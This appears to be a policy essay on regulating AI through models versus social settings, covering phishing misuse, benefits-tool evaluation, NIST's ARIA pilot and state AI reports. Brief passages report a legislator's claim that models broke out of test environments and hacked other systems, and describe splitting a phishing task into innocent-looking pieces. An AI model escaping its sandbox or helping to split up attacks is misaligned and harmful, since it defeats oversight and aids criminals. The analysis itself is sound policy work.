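Narayanan and Kapoor's best example is phishing. A criminal asks a model to write an email telling an employee that a project is overdue and that she should open the attached file. Nothing in the text is malicious, because a manager could send the same message. The harm is in the attachment, which the model has no access to. A developer could stop the model from helping only by making it refuse to write ordinary emails, so they want the main defences to be email scanners and lists of blocked websites. They make a similar point about biological weapons, since most of an attacker's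 questions would be about general biology.

They limit the claim mainly to misuse and think it applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also grant that some outputs, such as sexual images of children, are harmful whatever anyone does with them, and that developers should train models to refuse those requests. They still want red-teaming, but as an early warning of what attackers will soon be able to do. They call the 10^26 compute threshold rather arbitrary.

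Narayanan and Kapoor want regulators to consider only the risk a model adds to what is already possible. SB 53, a California law, partly reflects this approach by excluding information that people could find elsewhere in much the same form.

Cullen O'Keefe (2024), in *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property*, replied that it sometimes makes sense to intervene on the model and sometimes on the system or its setting, and that blanket statements ruling out either are unhelpful. Similarly, a government has good reason to inspect a car's brakes even though they don't determine whether a journey is safe. Narayanan and Kapoor could accept that, since they don't consider work on models useless. They could still disagree with O'Keefe about how much protection such work can provide, which depends on the harm.

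The phishing example is also dated, because it assumes a model that writes a message with no other information about the plan. AI agents now carry out long tasks, and an agent that builds the fake login page, sends the emails and collects the passwords has most of the context that Narayanan and Kapoor said was missing. A careful criminal can still divide the work into innocent-looking pieces, but that takes more effort.

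### The case for rules on models

No regulator can list every use of a general capability. A model that is good at finding flaws in software can help a bank's security team or a thief, through any product built on it. A government that regulated only by setting would need a rule for each setting, and would probably write many of those rules after the damage was done. Few companies train frontier models, so testing at those companies can reveal dangers in settings that nobody has thought of yet.

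This argument gets stronger as the possible harm gets worse. Chen and Metcalf's method relies on watching people use a technology. At Duke, the developers learned only after the launch how much work the nurses' calls involved, and there was time to adjust. Nobody can study an engineered epidemic that way and then correct the design. Governments need evidence about harms of this kind before deployment, and much of it has to come from testing the model. Chen and Metcalf don't answer this objection in the brief.

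Narayanan and Kapoor offer a partial answer. A would-be bioterrorist must obtain materials, grow the pathogen without becoming infected, and spread it. Governments can put checks on suppliers and laboratories at those points, whatever information a model can provide. But this answer weakens as models get better at guiding practical work, and someone has to test the models to find out whether they have improved.

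Defences such as email scanners protect only the organisations that maintain them. A small clinic may not have staff with time to maintain a scanner, but limits on what models will do for attackers can still protect it from some attacks.

Harm can also begin before deployment. In her office's announcement of the SAFE AI Act, Congresswoman Sara Jacobs complained that companies' models were already breaking out of test environments and hacking other companies' systems. A regulator who waited for a hospital or an employer to adopt the product would miss such cases. SB 53 addresses part of this problem by requiring large developers to assess catastrophic risks from internal use of their models, but an incident that doesn't meet its definition of catastrophe could still go unreported.

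Advocates of the sociotechnical approach usually reply that the two approaches are complementary. The brief calls technical safeguards necessary, and Chen accepts that advanced specifications matter. This seems logically right, since researchers can test a model to learn what it could do and study a workplace to learn what happens there. But a legislature still has to decide which to do first and how to divide a budget. The two approaches can also compete. If a federal law on catastrophic risk could pass only with a broad override of state laws, a state could lose its rules on hiring software in exchange for tests that have nothing to do with hiring.

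## How could governments apply the approach, and what has been tried?

Governments could apply much of the approach with powers they already have, by changing how they test, buy and staff AI systems. The rest would need new law. Chen and Metcalf make nine recommendations, three for each question, in *Answering Three Sociotechnical Questions*, the companion sheet to their brief. The table sorts them by what a government would have to do.

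| Type | Recommendation | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Add continuing checks on real-world effects to technical audits | Surrounding systems |
| Evaluation | Stop using AI that fails to show real-world effectiveness | Problem to solve |
| Research and hiring | Fund research on AI's economic, environmental, social and political effects | Surrounding systems |
| Research and hiring | Include people trained to study social dynamics in the "AI workforce" | Surrounding systems |
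| Bans and appeals | Ban AI where the stakes are too high, however accurate it is, as in public benefits decisions or criminal justice | Problem to solve |
| Bans and appeals | Require recourse to a human, or an appeal, when an algorithm fails | Problem to solve |
| Worker and data rights | Give workers more say over workplace technology, stop employers' unlawful interference with organising, and ban surveillance that deters it | Power |
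| Worker and data rights | Limit data collection, and possibly ban it in high-risk cases such as mass biometric surveillance | Power |
| Worker and data rights | Require algorithmic systems to be transparent and explainable | Power |

The sheet has no costs, deadlines or order of priority. Two of its recommendations would also have posed problems for Sepsis Watch, the brief's own hospital example. Sepsis Watch's model produces scores without explanations, so a strict duty of explainability could have kept it out of the hospital. Duke also had no published patient outcomes five years after the launch. Chen and Metcalf don't say how long a hospital has to produce evidence of effectiveness, so it is unclear whether Duke would have failed that requirement.

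### Hiring, buying and setting standards

Oduro and Kneese, also at Data & Society, make more specific proposals for how agencies should work in *AI Governance Needs Sociotechnical Expertise*. They want the federal government to hire humanities and social science researchers without also requiring technical skills. They want agencies to buy only from vendors who can show that they have studied how their product works among people. They also want every official standard for assessing AI to include social science methods.

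Oduro and Kneese's best example is housing. Researchers and community organisations, with support from the federal housing department, ran large audits that revealed discrimination against Black homebuyers and tenants. A similar audit could test the software that now often helps to approve tenants. Their example of two crashes of self-driving test vehicles is less persuasive. The vehicles had suitable safety features, but the human operators seldom used them or used them hesitantly. That is a good reason to employ someone who understands operators, but safety engineers have long studied operators, as Oduro and Kneese point out.

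The brief relied on three federal efforts: a hiring drive called the National AI Talent Surge, NIST's new AI Safety Institute, and a March 2024 memo from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) on agencies' use of AI. The memo already contained a version of Chen and Metcalf's second question. Agencies had to document an AI system's purpose and expected benefit. If they couldn't quantify the benefit, they had to show that AI suited the task better than the alternatives.

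The Trump administration replaced the memo in April 2025. Tech Policy Press' *Accelerating AI in the US Government* reports that the new memo drops the words "equity" and "bias", along with the testing requirements for systems that affect people's rights or safety. The claim about testing seems overstated. According to *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda*, a law article, both administrations' memos set minimum risk-management practices that agencies must have in place before they use AI, and an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute describes the agencies' duty to test their own systems as intact.

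The people responsible for those practices have different priorities now. Agencies still have chief AI officers, but Tech Policy Press says their job has moved from managing risk to speeding up purchases. The AI Safety Institute has become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that agencies were adopting AI faster and that a handful of large ones accounted for most of the use. It still recommended more support for AI literacy among staff.

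### Testing a benefits tool at three levels

An agency following the approach would need a way to test a particular system. Laura Weidinger and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, proposed one in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (2023). Their method starts with what the system can do, which is what most safety tests examine. It then adds two layers, which examine what happens when people interact with the system and how the system affects the economy, society and the natural environment. According to *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (Gandhi, Cihon and colleagues, 2025), the Weidinger group's review of existing practice found that these broader evaluations were rare.

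Suppose a benefits office is considering a tool that reads applications and recommends whether to pay. Caseworkers make the final decision.

At the capability layer, the office would run the tool on old applications for which experienced staff have agreed on the right answer. It would count the eligible people the tool would refuse and the ineligible people it would pay, and check whether errors are more common for some groups, such as disabled applicants or people with little English.

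At the interaction layer, the office would give caseworkers realistic files, some with a deliberately wrong recommendation, and see how often they notice the error. Some caseworkers should get the same files without recommendations, because staff also make mistakes without software. The office would also watch applicants fill in the form.

The third layer takes the longest. The office could introduce the tool at its branches in random order and compare the branches that have it with those that don't have it yet. It would track how many eligible people receive money, how long they wait, how many fall behind on rent, and whether some people stop applying.

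With invented numbers, it is possible to see what a test of the model alone would miss. The number of eligible applicants who wrongly end up with nothing is:

eligible applicants × model's error rate × share of errors caseworkers miss × share of refusals not reversed on appeal

If 10,000 eligible people apply, the tool wrongly recommends refusing 5 per cent, caseworkers miss 80 per cent of those errors, and three-quarters of the wrongly refused never win an appeal, the result is:

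10,000 × 0.05 × 0.80 × 0.75 = 300 people

If caseworkers had more time and missed only 40 per cent of the errors, the number would fall to 150. A model with half the error rate would also bring it down to 150, provided caseworkers stayed as alert as before. The office could choose whichever was cheaper, but it would know it had a choice only if it measured both the model and the caseworkers.

Chen and Metcalf would not let the office reach this stage, because they want to ban AI from decisions on public benefits, however accurate it is. They don't explain whether the ban covers a tool that only makes recommendations, or why an office should reject a tool that had passed at all three layers and got benefits to more eligible people. One possible reason is that people are entitled to have a human decide whether they get help buying food, but that is a moral claim that no evaluation could confirm.

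### NIST's pilot

NIST has tried something close to the first two layers. In 2024 it began a research programme, Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA), to fill gaps in measuring how technology "integrates with society" (NIST, 2024). In *NIST Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) Pilot Evaluation Plan*, Schwartz, Fiscus and colleagues (2024) proposed to study models and their users together.

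Five organisations submitted seven applications to the pilot, according to Amironesei, Godil and colleagues (2025) in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*. NIST tested the applications using fixed prompts, red teamers who tried to make them break their rules, and ordinary users. It used harmless tasks to represent dangerous ones. A chatbot that had to discuss a television series without giving away the plot stood in for systems that must protect private or dangerous information. A meal planner represented the risks of personalised advice, and a travel planner represented the risk of confident falsehoods.

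This was a safe way to try the method, but a chatbot that reveals the ending of *Friends* might still protect a medical record, since its developer probably worked much harder on privacy.

Annotators judged 508 conversations, and testers filled in questionnaires. NIST (2025) published example scores for three applications, on a scale from 0 to 10 where higher means riskier:

| Test | Travel planner | TV chatbot | Meal planner |
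|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Ordinary users | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| Overall | 2.88 | 4.29 | 6.30 |

In these examples, the scores for red teaming and ordinary users are averages of the annotators' and testers' ratings, and the overall score is the worst of the three. NIST warns that comparing the columns is meaningless because each represents a different application doing a different task.

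The TV chatbot looked riskiest when tested with ordinary users, and the meal planner looked riskiest when tested with fixed prompts. Those prompts included a request for hamburgers "the more raw, the better", which few ordinary users would make. A regulator with only the fixed-prompt results would have underestimated the risk of the TV chatbot and perhaps overestimated the risk of the meal planner. The three tests used partly different questionnaires, though, which may explain some of the difference in results.

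Annotators in the pilot also found it hard to judge whether a chatbot had broken its rules, even though the rules were about recipes and plot twists. Before NIST calibrated their answers, they recorded "unable to determine" in 111 of 741 judgements.

ARIA did not reach the third layer. NIST asked testers how likely they were to cook the recommended meal, but an evaluation of wider effects would have to find out whether they cooked it and whether anyone fell ill. The programme was still active in 2026, when NIST published a manual, dated 18 September, for planning ARIA-style evaluations. The month before, NIST had asked for comments on a draft method for organisations that want to design their own tests around real-world risks, according to UMBC (2026), a university in Maryland. But ARIA is a research programme, and no agency has to use it before buying anything. Its then leader told AFCEA,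 a professional association for defence and communications technology, that NIST had not designed it for oversight or certification.

### Duties in law and advice to lawmakers

The European Union has written some of this into law. Article 27 of the AI Act requires public bodies, and some private ones, to assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of high-risk AI system. They must describe how they will use the system, who could be harmed, and how people can complain. A European benefits office would have to answer several of Chen and Metcalf's questions in writing. The duty was due to start in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to December 2027 at the latest.

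However, the office would be assessing itself, and an office that has already paid for a tool has a reason to find no problems with it. The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay criticises the Act for largely leaving risk assessment to the organisations that supply and use AI, with little outside involvement.

Much of the activity in the United States is at state level. In *Regulating AI*, Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues (2026) found that 31 states had set up committees to study AI, and analysed the 18 that had published reports. They scored how fully each report discussed benefits and risks in nine areas. For government services, the reports earned 83 per cent of the possible points on benefits and 58 per cent on risks. No report mentioned any risk in agriculture.

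They also compared the reports with 65 documents in the AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of risks from the research literature. A third of the research documents discussed people losing control over their own decisions, compared with 5 per cent of the state reports. Half of the state reports discussed systems that work worse for some groups, compared with 17 per cent of the research documents. The state committees also neglected the dangers that frontier-model laws address. Nearly half of the research documents discussed AI pursuing goals that conflict with human ones, and none of the state reports did. So in these states, at least, worry about catastrophe does not explain the neglect of social questions.

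The comparison is rough. The catalogue consists of documents written to classify risks, so they list more risks than the state reports do. Most of the state reports also date from 2023 to early 2025. The cut-off for flagging individual gaps was lenient, since chance alone would produce a gap above it about one time in five. A gap as wide as 48 per cent to zero is unlikely to be noise, but some of the smaller ones could be.

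Industry was well represented in the committees' work. In New Jersey, 19 of the 35 outside participants came from companies and three from civic groups. A committee that hears mostly from sellers will learn more about what a product can do than about how it affects the people it is used on, though this doesn't prove that companies wrote the conclusions.

Better representation may not be enough either. In *Troubling translation* (2025), Oduro, Marwick and colleagues examine two attempts to bring researchers and government together. The first is a consortium that NIST launched with more than 200 companies, universities and civil society groups to support its AI Safety Institute. In a Tech Policy Press op-ed, *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable Tech Innovators*, Oduro calls it an "uphill battle" to get the concerns of academics and civil society into NIST's work, and finds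 that bias often received too little attention. The second is the Public Technology Leadership Collaborative, a Data & Society group in which researchers and government leaders learn from one another.

Oduro, Marwick and colleagues conclude that researchers need lasting relationships with officials, and that putting findings into simpler language isn't enough. This is plausible, and it fits the Coal Board's indifference to the Durham results. But according to Data & Society, co-author Charley Johnson used to lead the collaborative, so the article is partly a self-assessment.

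### The cost of finding out

Evaluating social effects is slow. A vendor might replace a sepsis model before researchers can finish a trial large enough to separate the model's contribution from the nurses'. General-purpose models are even harder to evaluate, as Oduro and Kneese concede, because researchers can't list the effects of a system that has no fixed set of uses or users.

Gandhi and colleagues suggest a cheaper substitute, at least for cyber attacks and chemical or biological weapons. They would score a country on how exposed it is, how well it could cope with a shock and how well it could adapt, using statistics such as hospital capacity or the number of cybersecurity specialists. When they tried this on Australia, they found no cybersecurity index detailed enough to use and had no baseline for judging whether the country was prepared enough. Because the method measures a country's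 readiness, even a perfect version could not detect harm from a particular benefits tool.

Agencies already hold much of the data they need to assess a tool's effects. A benefits office, for example, records how many refusals it reverses on appeal, how long people wait and how many claims it receives. If it introduces a tool one branch at a time, comparing branches with and without the tool takes little more than time. These records are incomplete and miss people who gave up without appealing, but they are far better than nothing. Governments could reserve expensive studies for systems that affect many people or do damage that is hard to undo.

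### Who answers for a wrong refusal?

The brief gives no rule for dividing responsibility, so everyone involved can blame someone else. Sharing responsibility among all of them could leave a person harmed by the tool with nobody to sue. If the tool wrongly refuses a disabled man his benefits, for example, the vendor can blame the caseworker who approved the refusal, the caseworker can blame the targets that left two minutes for each file, and the agency can blame the vendor.

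The Knight First Amendment Institute's essay gives a partial answer. It recommends that organisations deploying AI handle the risks of their particular use and leave systemic risks to others, and that outside experts help decide where to intervene. It also cites the example of cars, whose manufacturers must account for "ordinary abuse" by drivers, even abuse that a contract forbids. The example supplies the premise missing from the brief, that a company is responsible for misuse it could reasonably have foreseen.

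In the benefits office example, that could mean the agency owes the man his money and a quick correction, since only the agency can reopen his case. The agency could then recover its costs from the vendor if the model was less accurate than promised, or if the vendor knew that hurried staff tend to approve whatever the screen shows. Lawmakers would have to put these rules into law, because the sociotechnical analysis identifies who contributed to the error but does not rank them by responsibility.

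Existing law may not help him much. *Regulating Government AI and the Challenge of Sociotechnical Design*, a review of research on government AI, warns that agencies are adopting AI in areas where officials have wide discretion and the law has long tolerated incomplete accountability. A right of appeal to a human, which Chen and Metcalf recommend, could therefore help him more than a theory of shared liability.

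### Evidence and values

Chen and Metcalf call their approach an empirical method, but it leads them to recommend stronger protection for workers who organise. Someone who thinks unions do more harm than good could accept every observation about home-care aides and still reject the recommendation. Data & Society also says in *Policy Engagement* that it seeks "structural solutions, not technological tweaks", so it has a preference before any study begins, even though a tweak to the interface might sometimes have been the right answer at Duke.

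Chen and Metcalf's opponents have values too. Migineishvili and colleagues relay the argument that ordinary risk regulation takes the adoption of AI for granted and tends to overlook harms that are hard to count. This is a fair point against anyone who presents technical testing as neutral, but it doesn't show that Chen and Metcalf's values are right.

*A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy* could be more open about its aims. Ben Green, who teaches public policy at the University of Michigan, also wants to judge algorithms by their effects in the world. In *A Data Science Playbook for Social Justice*, he told Hendrix (2026) about a book whose subtitle states that its methods are meant to promote social justice, so readers who don't share that aim at least know where they disagree.

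Evidence can still settle part of the dispute. If caseworkers who help design a tool catch more of its errors, even an official who cares only about accuracy has a reason to consult them. The two OMB memos also suggest that some of the method can remain in place when an administration's values change, because the second administration removed the language of equity but kept minimum checks before agencies use AI. Supporters of a ban on AI in benefits decisions "regardless of technical accuracy" can't rely on evidence about accuracy and will have to persuade people on moral grounds.
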